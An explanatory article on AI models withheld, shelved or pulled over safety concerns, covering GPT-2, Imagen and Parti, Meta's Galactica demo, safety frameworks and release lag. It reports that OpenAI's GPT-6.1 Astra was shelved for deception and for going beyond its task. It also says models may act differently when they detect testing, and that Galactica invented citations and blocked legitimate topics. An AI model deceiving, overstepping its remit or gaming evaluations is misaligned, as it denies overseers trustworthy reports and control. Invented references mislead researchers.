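# AI models withheld, shelved or pulled over safety concerns

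## What it means to withhold, shelve or pull a model

Since 2019, several AI companies have kept a finished model back, cancelled or delayed its launch, or taken it down after people had begun to use it, and have given safety as the reason. The practice drew wide attention in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. In 2026 Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, opened its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and commentators soon compared the two decisions, as in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In the years between, developers also withheld, delayed or pulled image generators, voice cloners and video models. Whether holding a model back prevents any harm depends partly on factors outside the developer's control, above all how soon somebody else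 publishes a model with the same capabilities.

### How a model reaches people, and what a developer can undo

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model and alter it. Everyone else can use the model only in the ways the holder allows. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for release into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses a similar scale. In practice, developers have mostly taken one of five routes.

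| Route | What outsiders get | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description, test results and samples that the developer picked | Nothing: readers keep the method |
| Demo | A web page or app that answers their requests | The whole service |
| API | An interface through which their own software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers | The whole service, or one customer's account |
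| Restricted access | Any form of access, but only for approved people or organisations | Depends on whether the weights left the building |
| Open weights | The file itself | Nothing, once others have copied it |

When a model is offered through a demo or an API, its weights stay on the developer's or a host's servers. The operator can monitor what people ask for, block some requests, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Switching it off stops people from making new text and images with it, but those they have already made stay in circulation.

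Developers can do none of this once they have released a model's weights openly. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual wrongdoers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it again. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

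Restricted access is less secure if approved users receive the weights, because, as Solaiman points out, they can send the file to others. In 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Publishing a paper cannot be undone either, and a description of how the developer trained a model makes it easier to build another. A paper also gives outsiders very little to check. When DeepMind described its language model Gopher without offering access, only DeepMind could study how the model behaved and assess how dangerous it was.

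### Withheld, shelved, postponed, pulled

A *withheld* model is one that its developer announces or describes but does not offer to the public, like GPT-2 in February 2019. A *shelved* model is one whose planned launch the developer cancels. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. A *pulled* model is one that the developer removes after the public could use it. An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline in 2016 after users steered it into posting abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's study of GPT-2, mentions Tay.

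*Postponing* a launch means moving it to a later date while still intending to release the model. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. AINews quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that care was needed because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) recorded the delay as indefinite, and at the time nobody outside the company could have known whether the launch was postponed or cancelled. The model came out the next month. The label that fits a model can therefore change over time. None of these labels implies that the model is unused, since a developer may keep using internally a model it does not sell.

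### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, could continue a prompt for a page or more in plausible prose, though OpenAI estimated that only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate the production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training data and the training code, but published a paper and a much smaller model of 117 million parameters (later corrected to 124 million). It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give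 the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Many researchers called it a publicity stunt. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that academics who work on language commonly claimed OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. The launch gave this claim some support, since journalists got early access under an embargo, while Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. Sam Bowman of New York University had a different objection, that OpenAI's compromise slowed research and provided no real long-term safety.

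Jeremy Howard thought that OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that governance specialists reacted largely positively, even though they did not consider the model especially risky. The embargo is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a lab can enjoy publicity and also believe its own warning.

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full model with a *staged release*, in which a model is released in steps with a review between them. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside research organisations studied the unreleased version under agreements with OpenAI.

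By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his in defiance of OpenAI's policy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, former master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, published theirs. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices and that their copy scored much like the original on most of the test datasets. They argued that releasing it was safer than withholding it, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text that such models had written. To train the copy, they had to reconstruct the data that OpenAI had withheld.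 The reconstruction outlasted the model. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan called it a de facto industry standard.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It cited a Cornell University survey in which readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the version released in August. The version released in May scored 6.07. OpenAI also cited research at the Middlebury Institute showing that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detection software caught about 95% of the model's output, which the lab considered too low to rely on alone.

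OpenAI may have found no misuse in November because the fear was exaggerated, or because the delay prevented it. Exaggeration is the likelier explanation, since the August version wrote almost as convincingly and anyone could download it. But less than three months is a short trial, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Other groups had released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it finished its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had already said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staging did little for a model so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

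### The reasons developers give

In 2019, OpenAI said it was worried about *misuse*, harm that people deliberately cause with a model. Developers have also given other reasons. False or offensive output can hurt people who use a model with ordinary intentions, and offensive output had ended Tay before 2019. Sometimes a developer discovers that it skipped a test its own rules require, as the makers of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 did in 2024.

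A model may also misbehave without anyone asking it to, which researchers call *misalignment*. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, being more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. In other cases the developer is willing in principle to release the model but does not yet have the safeguards, such as a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for this reason and because of concerns about misuse.

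Some of these reasons last longer than others. Fear of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold a model once an equally capable one is on the market, since spammers and hackers can use that one instead. A tendency to deceive users remains a defect whatever competitors are selling. A skipped test delays a launch only until someone runs it and the model passes. Developers may also have reasons they don't mention. Solaiman notes that companies keep parts of their systems back to protect intellectual property and their lead over competitors. Outsiders can't tell a model withheld for profit from one withheld for safety.

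### System cards and safety frameworks

In 2019 OpenAI had no written rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to publish. Most large developers now have two kinds of document relevant to that decision.

A *system card* is the developer's report on what a model can do, what risks it carries and how it performed in safety tests. Developers usually publish it at launch, and it may be nearly all the evidence outsiders have about a model they cannot use. A *safety framework* is an earlier written policy on which test results require which safeguards. It consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security and monitoring before release if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023, so the older cases predate them.

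Crossing a threshold does not usually keep a model from being released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at its High level. At the next level, Critical, the company is to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. On 7 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet tighter security requirements. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and that the company had strengthened its protections. Meta's framework forbids release at its High level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The companies define their levels differently,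 but a worrying test result can lead to a release under one policy and a refusal under another.

The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The same survey found no standard outside audit of whether companies keep to their frameworks, and no established way to check a decision to accept a risk before release. California's SB 53 requires some openness about the frameworks, but it is too new to show much effect. Test results can also mislead, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but thought a private company should not be the one to make it.

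### Five questions, and the problem of lag

Cases can be compared on five points: what the developer withheld and from whom, what reason it stated, what evidence it published for that reason, what happened next, and how long the *lag* was. The lag is the time between the decision to withhold and the day a comparable capability became available to anyone.

The lag matters most where the stated reason is misuse, because it is the longest that withholding a model can delay that misuse. It is also the hardest of the five to measure, because it depends on what counts as "comparable". For GPT-2 the lag was about six months, counting from the announcement to the Brown students' full-size copy. If the danger was text that readers believe, the medium model released in May may already have been comparable, which would make the lag three months. For a capable team with $50,000 to spend, the lag was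 shorter than the public record shows, because several groups had working copies that they never published.

"Open to anyone" can mean that a model is available or that people can actually use it, a distinction made in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own machines takes at least eight specialised processors, at an initial cost of about $200,000. Most people would instead pay a hosting company for each request. The company can monitor them, and a criminal may care more about that than about the price. General estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from "only several months" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to about a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and an average over many benchmarks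 is a poor guide to a single skill such as imitating a voice.

The decision to withhold a model also affects the lag that is supposed to measure that decision's value. OpenAI's example persuaded Leahy to keep his copy private, and the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face adopted staged releases too, all of which lengthened the wait for a public equivalent. But Gokaslan and Cohen built and published their copy partly to show that OpenAI's strategy could not work.

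## Google's image generators Imagen and Parti, 2022

In 2022, Google announced Imagen and Parti, two models that turn a written description into a picture, but released neither. The Imagen paper came out on 23 May and the Parti paper on 22 June. Outsiders could read how the models worked and look at pictures Google had picked, but they could not type in their own descriptions. Google cited the risk of misuse, as OpenAI had when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, and the stereotypes and pornography in the web pictures it had trained the models on. By the end of August, anyone with a suitable graphics card could download and run a rival model, Stable Diffusion.

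### How the two models make a picture

Imagen is a *diffusion* model. During training, the developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the description. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Imagen first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. A language model with 4.6 billion parameters, trained only on text, interprets the description. The main finding was that enlarging this language model improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that generates them.

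Parti works more like GPT-2 in that it reads a description and predicts tokens one after another, but its tokens represent parts of a picture, and a decoder turns them into pixels. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) represented each picture as 1,024 tokens, each taken from a catalogue of 8,192 visual patterns. Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* compares these tokens to puzzle pieces. The largest version of Parti had 20 billion parameters.

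Both teams measured quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, where lower is better. On a standard set of captioned photographs, Imagen scored 7.27 and Parti 7.23, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The gap between Google's two models means little, especially because Parti made 16 pictures for each caption and a second model chose the best match, while Imagen's pictures were unselected.

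FID does not fully match human judgement, so both teams also had people rate the pictures. Raters shown an Imagen picture beside a real photograph chose Imagen's as more realistic 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to 43.9% for captions that did not mention people. In a similar test, raters preferred Parti's picture to a real one 45.2% of the time. Saharia and colleagues also wrote 200 difficult descriptions, called DrawBench, on which raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 and to Latent Diffusion, an open model. Outsiders could use the descriptions but could not repeat the comparison, because they had no access to Imagen.

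### Google's reasons and the evidence for them

Saharia and colleagues wrote that they had decided not to release Imagen's code or a public demo partly because people could use image generators for harassment and to spread misinformation. They were also worried about the training data. Imagen was trained on about 460 million captioned pictures from Google's internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public collection scraped from the web. Google had filtered some of this material, but an outside audit of LAION-400M had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. On the Imagen project page, the team ruled out public use "without further safeguards in place". Visitors could only combine preset phrases, for example to get a picture of a raccoon in a cowboy hat riding a bike.

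Yu and colleagues gave much the same reasons for withholding Parti's weights, code and data. They had heavily filtered most of their training data. Later in training they added LAION-400M, which improved the pictures but also led the model to produce some that were unsuitable for work. Part of the danger therefore came from Google's choice to improve quality, and the company could presumably have trained a cleaner, somewhat weaker model for release. On deepfakes, the team warned that people could mistake generated pictures for real photographs. Its example was a blog post about holiday photographs the blogger had faked with DALL-E 2, which people outside OpenAI were already using.

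The evidence on bias was limited. Saharia and colleagues reported "small scale internal assessments" in which Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. They published no figures for either and left a thorough study to future work. Yu and colleagues reported only informal testing of Parti, in which requests for wedding clothes seemed to produce stereotypically female and Western outfits.

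Saharia and colleagues pointed out that few methods existed for measuring such bias. They named one exception, DALL-Eval, a test suite that covers reasoning and social bias. The Parti team used DALL-Eval's method for checking whether pictures matched their captions but published no DALL-Eval results on bias.

Neither team ran an experiment on harassment or misinformation. The closest evidence is the realism ratings, which suggest that Imagen was weakest at depicting people, as most deepfakes require. This is too little evidence to show how harmful the models would have been, but it was a better reason to wait than to release them, because Google had not shown that they were safe either.

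### What the public could use, and when

| Date | Event | Time since the Imagen paper |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | OpenAI opens DALL-E 2 to 200 selected users | Before it |
| 23 May 2022 | Google publishes the Imagen paper | 0 days |
| 22 June 2022 | Google publishes the Parti paper | 30 days |
| 20 July 2022 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people to DALL-E 2 | 58 days |
| Late July 2022 | Anyone can sign up for Midjourney, a rival generator | About nine weeks |
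| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion's weights | 91 days |
| 28 September 2022 | OpenAI drops DALL-E 2's waiting list | 128 days |
| 2 November 2022 | Google previews two narrow Imagen demos | 163 days |
| December 2023 | Google launches Imagen 2 | About 19 months |

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and gave people access gradually. On 18 May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million pictures and that OpenAI would now admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the pictures that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations of its rules. That comes to at most about 450 pictures. The figure is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had chosen these users and closed the accounts of those it caught breaking its rules.

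By July, DALL·E rejected attempts to depict public figures and blocked violent, sexual and political pictures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI had also removed the most explicit material from the training data. To reduce stereotyping, it changed how the system handled requests such as "CEO" that did not specify race or gender. When the waiting list ended in September, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited the wider release to better filters, which the company had improved by watching how people used the system. Stable Diffusion had come out 37 days earlier, so competition may have hurried OpenAI, but the company did not mention it.

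The startup Midjourney was less careful. It began its open beta the week after OpenAI's July announcement, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney*. Vice found few explicit protections beyond automatic blocking of certain keywords, and the company had published nothing about its training data.

Stable Diffusion went further because its developers gave away the weights. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway led the work with Stability AI, which first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers in the second week of August. On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights for everyone. "They released the whole thing", the programmer Simon Willison wrote a week later in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). The model needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a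 good home computer could run it.

### Was Stable Diffusion comparable?

The lag until Stable Diffusion's official release on 22 August was 91 days for Imagen and 61 for Parti. Counting to the leak of its weights instead would shorten both lags by at most two weeks. These figures are meaningful only if Stable Diffusion could do what Google's models could.

Nobody outside Google could run Imagen and Stable Diffusion side by side, so the evidence on their relative quality is indirect. CompVis warned in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that the model could not write legible text, might get faces wrong, and struggled with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Google's models also had trouble with spatial arrangements, but they could often put a short phrase on a sign.

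Stable Diffusion also interpreted descriptions with CLIP, a smaller text model than the one Imagen used. Saharia and colleagues had tested Imagen with both. The two versions did about equally well on simple captions, but on DrawBench raters preferred the one with the larger language model. Imagen was therefore probably better than Stable Diffusion, especially for complicated requests.

Stable Diffusion had much weaker safeguards than DALL-E 2. According to ETCentric, it lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier that removes unwanted pictures by default, but users could readily adjust it. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use. To fake a photograph of a politician, someone needs a model that will draw the politician more than one that can follow a long description.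 Stable Diffusion was therefore comparable to Imagen for this kind of misuse, and 91 days is a fair estimate of the lag.

How long people had to wait for an alternative to Imagen depended on what they needed. Those who would accept rougher pictures didn't have to wait, because Latent Diffusion, an earlier model from the same research group as Stable Diffusion, was already available when Google announced Imagen. Those who needed Imagen's ability to handle long descriptions or lettering had to wait longer than 91 days.

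Google kept Imagen's weights private but published the method, and within three months an open model, Stable Diffusion, was using part of it. Stable Diffusion's developers credited the Imagen paper with the idea of using a fixed, already trained text model to interpret descriptions.

Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger successor to the dataset that had worried Google. CompVis warned that LAION-5B contained adult material and was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms", and that the model often defaulted to white and Western cultures. Google withheld its models partly because of problems like these, while Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a warning.

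### Google's later releases

Google's first public demos of Imagen were very narrow. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022) reported on 2 November that the company would add two demos to AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying out experimental AI. In City Dreamer, users chose a theme such as pumpkins or denim and got buildings to match. In Wobble, they designed a small monster. Creative Bloq noted that people had to join a waiting list to use them. The restrictions left little room for deepfakes, but Google would also learn little about how people might misuse a general image generator.

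Imagen 2 followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 2* says that people could use the model in the chatbot Gemini, Google's AI search and an experimental tool called ImageFX, and that developers could reach it through an API. Google checked the training data, the users' requests and the finished pictures, and its filters were meant to block pictures that were violent, offensive or sexually explicit, or that showed named individuals. Some approved business customers could add an invisible watermark called SynthID, which software can detect even in cropped or compressed pictures.

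### What the delay achieved

Withholding Imagen did little to prevent misuse after 22 August 2022. From then on, people who wanted to harass or deceive others could run Stable Diffusion on their own computers, where no company could see their requests. Imagen would have given them only somewhat better images. Withholding it had limited benefit even before that date, because cruder open models already existed and Midjourney opened to the public in July.

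The case for withholding is stronger when it rests on stereotypes. Stable Diffusion's biases did not reduce Imagen's, and a biased generator built into Google's products would have added to the number of stereotyped images. But Google DeepMind published no bias measurements in its description of Imagen 2, so it is hard to tell whether the extra time solved the problem that the 2022 paper described.

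The delay also gave Google time to build filters, but Google probably did not need 19 months. OpenAI had announced several similar protections by July 2022 and had developed them while people were using DALL-E 2. That approach carried some risk for the public, but Google could have done the same with a hosted version of Imagen. Google's refusal to publish the weights is easier to defend, because publishing them could not be undone.

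## Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work. It took the demo down two days later, after scientists complained that Galactica wrote false statements in the style of an encyclopedia and cited papers that did not exist. Because the demo was public, users found these faults within hours. Outsiders could only guess at the faults of Imagen, which Google had announced without giving the public access. Less than two weeks after the Galactica demo closed, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references but stayed online.

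### A language model trained on papers

Galactica's team of about eight people came from Papers with Code, a website Meta had bought in 2019 that links research papers to their software. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues argued in *Galactica* (2022) that search engines help scientists find documents but leave them to read the documents and combine the information themselves. The team hoped a language model could absorb the literature and write reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request.

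Galactica's training text contained 106 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), 83% of them from 48 million papers. Most of the rest came from computer code, reference works and scientific databases. Ordinary web pages made up only about 1% of the total, whereas most language models of the time learned mainly from text scraped from the web. The team trained five versions, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, with about four passes through the text.

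Two pairs of special markers set Galactica apart. One pair enclosed every citation in the training text, which gave the cited paper's title and an author's surname. A user could type a sentence and add the opening marker, and the model would suggest a reference. The other pair enclosed step-by-step working, so that the model could write out intermediate results before answering.

| Test | Galactica, largest version | Comparison |
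|---|---|---|
| Writing out an equation from its name | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 41.3% | Chinchilla (DeepMind): 35.7% |
| Harder mathematics problems (MATH) | 20.4% | PaLM (Google): 8.8% |
| Questions on medical research (PubMedQA) | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 26% | OPT (Meta): 21% |

These were good results for a model much smaller than PaLM, though some need a caveat. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematics, scored 33.6% on MATH. Taylor and colleagues had also included PubMedQA's practice questions in Galactica's training text. The last row matters most for what followed. The team conceded that its 26% was still low and concluded that carefully chosen training text did not by itself make a model truthful.

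### Why it invented references

Like GPT-2, Galactica writes by picking one likely token after another. After its citation marker, the likely tokens are those that begin a suitable title. If thousands of papers cite the same famous article, its exact title is by far the most likely continuation, and the model reproduces it. On an obscure topic, many partly learned titles fit about equally well, so the model may begin with words from one, finish with words from another and add the surname of a researcher in the field. The result looks right because every part is typical, but the model has no catalogue for checking whether the paper exists.

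Taylor and colleagues tested how well Galactica could cite by giving it passages from papers it had not seen in training, cut off just before a reference. The largest version named the right work 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best of three search tools. Galactica did better, at 51.9%, when asked for the paper that had introduced a particular machine-learning method or dataset. A wrong answer could be a real paper that the passage had not cited, rather than an invented one. Still, anyone who relied on Galactica for references would have had to check them all.

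The team knew that Galactica could invent citations. It had tried identifying papers by code numbers instead of titles, and found that titles gave more accurate citations overall but led the smaller versions to invent more. The team also warned in the paper that developers needed a way to verify a model's output before building products on it. The team had used Galactica to suggest missing citations for the paper itself.

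The demo's temperature setting made matters worse. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Ross Taylor, who led the project, later told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised it to 0.7 because this improved the prose, at the expense of the citations. An unexpected word does little harm to an essay, but in a cited title it can make the citation refer to a paper that doesn't exist.

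### Two days online

Mathematicians who use Lean, a program that checks proofs, documented some of the clearest failures. On 17 November, van Doorn and Commelin (2022) shared some of the demo's output in the Lean users' chat forum. When asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern proof in Lean, Galactica described a video game published by Ubisoft. When asked to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it produced tidy code for a different, false claim, that if an odd prime *p* divides *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ − *c*ᵖ, then *p* divides *a*, *b* or *c*. For example, if *p* = 3, *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the expression equals 15, which is divisible by 3, but none of *a*, *b* and *c* is.

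Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that Galactica produced citations with real researchers' names for papers and code that did not exist. Galactica also refused some legitimate requests. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter. Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had blocked certain words, and said the blocking had caused a backlash of its own.

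Experts quoted in AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* called Galactica's output "statistical nonsense" and predicted an era of "deep scientific fakes". Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, feared that people would use the model to generate papers that sounded authoritative but were badly wrong, according to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*.

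### Meta's explanations

*Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) quotes the short notice in which Papers with Code announced the closure. The team thanked people for their feedback, wrote that it had "paused the demo for now", and pointed researchers to the models. The team did not mention any danger or fault. When Vice asked Meta for comment, the company referred it to the notice.

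Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users, tweeting "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", in a passage that the blogger Hasnain reposted. On launch day LeCun had promised that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". In The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) he called Galactica a demo rather than a finished product, and compared it to a car's driving assistant, which helps the driver without replacing them.

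A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave an explicit safety reason for closing the demo. She told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that Meta had closed it so that people "were not misled into using it". She said that Galactica had been "absolutely a research project", but that the public had treated it as a product for writing papers.

LeCun's complaint about misuse is the weakest of these explanations. Some people did try to get absurd articles, but the mathematicians were asking about mathematics, an ordinary use of a scientific model. Pineau's account fits the events better, although Meta had encouraged the expectations she described by advertising that Galactica could summarise the literature and solve mathematical problems. There may also be other reasons. Taylor told Lambert that he was not sure he could discuss why the demo came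 down, and that the true reasons would astonish people.

### What stayed available

Meta pulled only the demo. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, noted that the code stayed open to everyone. People could also still download the weights in several sizes, with instructions for running them, according to Weights & Biases' *Galactica*. The licence prohibited commercial use of the weights. In 2025, Google similarly removed its Gemma model from a web interface but left the weights online.

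The lag was therefore zero for anyone with suitable hardware. The largest version needed a single server with Nvidia's A100 chips, and the smallest ran on an ordinary computer. Closing the demo did little to stop anyone determined to produce fake papers, but it did protect casual visitors, who might have believed what they read and would never have installed the model themselves. Protecting them matches the reason Pineau gave.

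### Why ChatGPT stayed online

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Meta closed the demo. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, although people quickly noticed that it made things up too. In 2023 the researchers Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that 55% of the citations were fake. Pineau said that Galactica had invented less than other models, but she gave no figures, and nobody appears to have tested the demo the same way. ChatGPT was clearly too unreliable for accuracy to explain why it stayed online.

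One proposed explanation is that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback, using people's ratings of its answers to teach it to give the kind they preferred. Galactica was a base model, meaning it had learned only to continue text. Lambert recalled that it would write a decent poem only if the user phrased the request as the heading of a document. Feedback made ChatGPT easier to use and better at declining offensive requests, but did not stop it from inventing references, the fault in Galactica that had most angered scientists. Taylor doubted that such training would have saved Galactica.

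The companies' promises explain more. OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers and that this was hard to fix. Meta had also warned people. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor wrote that the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, or content the model makes up. But those disclaimers contradicted Meta's advertising, especially LeCun's promise of relevant references.

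Galactica and ChatGPT also attracted different users. Galactica's users were mostly scientists, who could spot a false reference and had reason to resent one attributed to a colleague. Taylor thought people had compared Galactica with search engines, where accuracy comes first. People who asked ChatGPT for a poem or a draft email didn't need references. The chat format probably helped ChatGPT too, because an answer in a conversation looks more provisional than a finished encyclopedia article.

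Taylor also blamed Meta's reputation, which had suffered since the 2016 US election, and thought the breakthrough was always more likely to come from a company with a better one. Nobody can test this properly, because no other company released the same model. Language models were also OpenAI's main business, whereas Taylor said they were not a priority at Meta, so Meta had less to gain by waiting out the criticism.

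The best explanation is that Meta had presented Galactica as an authority on science. False references defeated the purpose of such a tool, while most ChatGPT users could ignore them. ChatGPT was not necessarily safer, since with so many more users it could spread far more invented references.

### What the team and Meta learned

In 2023 Taylor still considered the criticism overblown, but he also faulted his own team. It had been overstretched, he wrote, and had "lost situational awareness" by launching a demo of a base model without checks. One aim had been to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists had tried it on subjects it was not built for. He told Lambert that the team had also wanted to be first, knew that the public might not be ready, and took more risk than it should have. It had agreed with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build Galactica in as a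 writing assistant.

Pineau said that Meta had misjudged expectations and would now "manage the release". Meta had published Galactica without a guide to responsible use, and later learned to provide one. When it announced its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it offered no public demo and required researchers to apply for the weights. LeCun attributed this to Galactica's reception, saying that people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta and accused it of threatening to "destroy the fabric of society". Someone leaked Llama's weights a week after the announcement. Galactica's weights had been open, but restricting access to Llama's did not address the main complaint about Galactica, that it misled honest users. Llama could also invent references, but its first users were researchers who knew the model was experimental.

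### Invented references since 2022

The critics of 2022 were right that invented references would enter the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so the team counted only the rise in unmatched references above the level before ChatGPT. They estimated that four large archives would take in about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the rate of invented references was 0.27% in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, a medical archive, and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science preprint server.

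In a separate audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found invented references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those 53 were about 1% of the accepted papers, and three to five experts had reviewed each one.

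Such estimates are easy to get wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports that its initial estimate of the rate of invented citations in surveys of AI research fell from 17% to about 0.14% after errors in extracting and classifying the citations were corrected. Practical Neurology noted that Topaz's team could not establish what caused the fabrications it found, and fraudulent paper mills may account for some of them. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that AI is a major cause, because they found more invented references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

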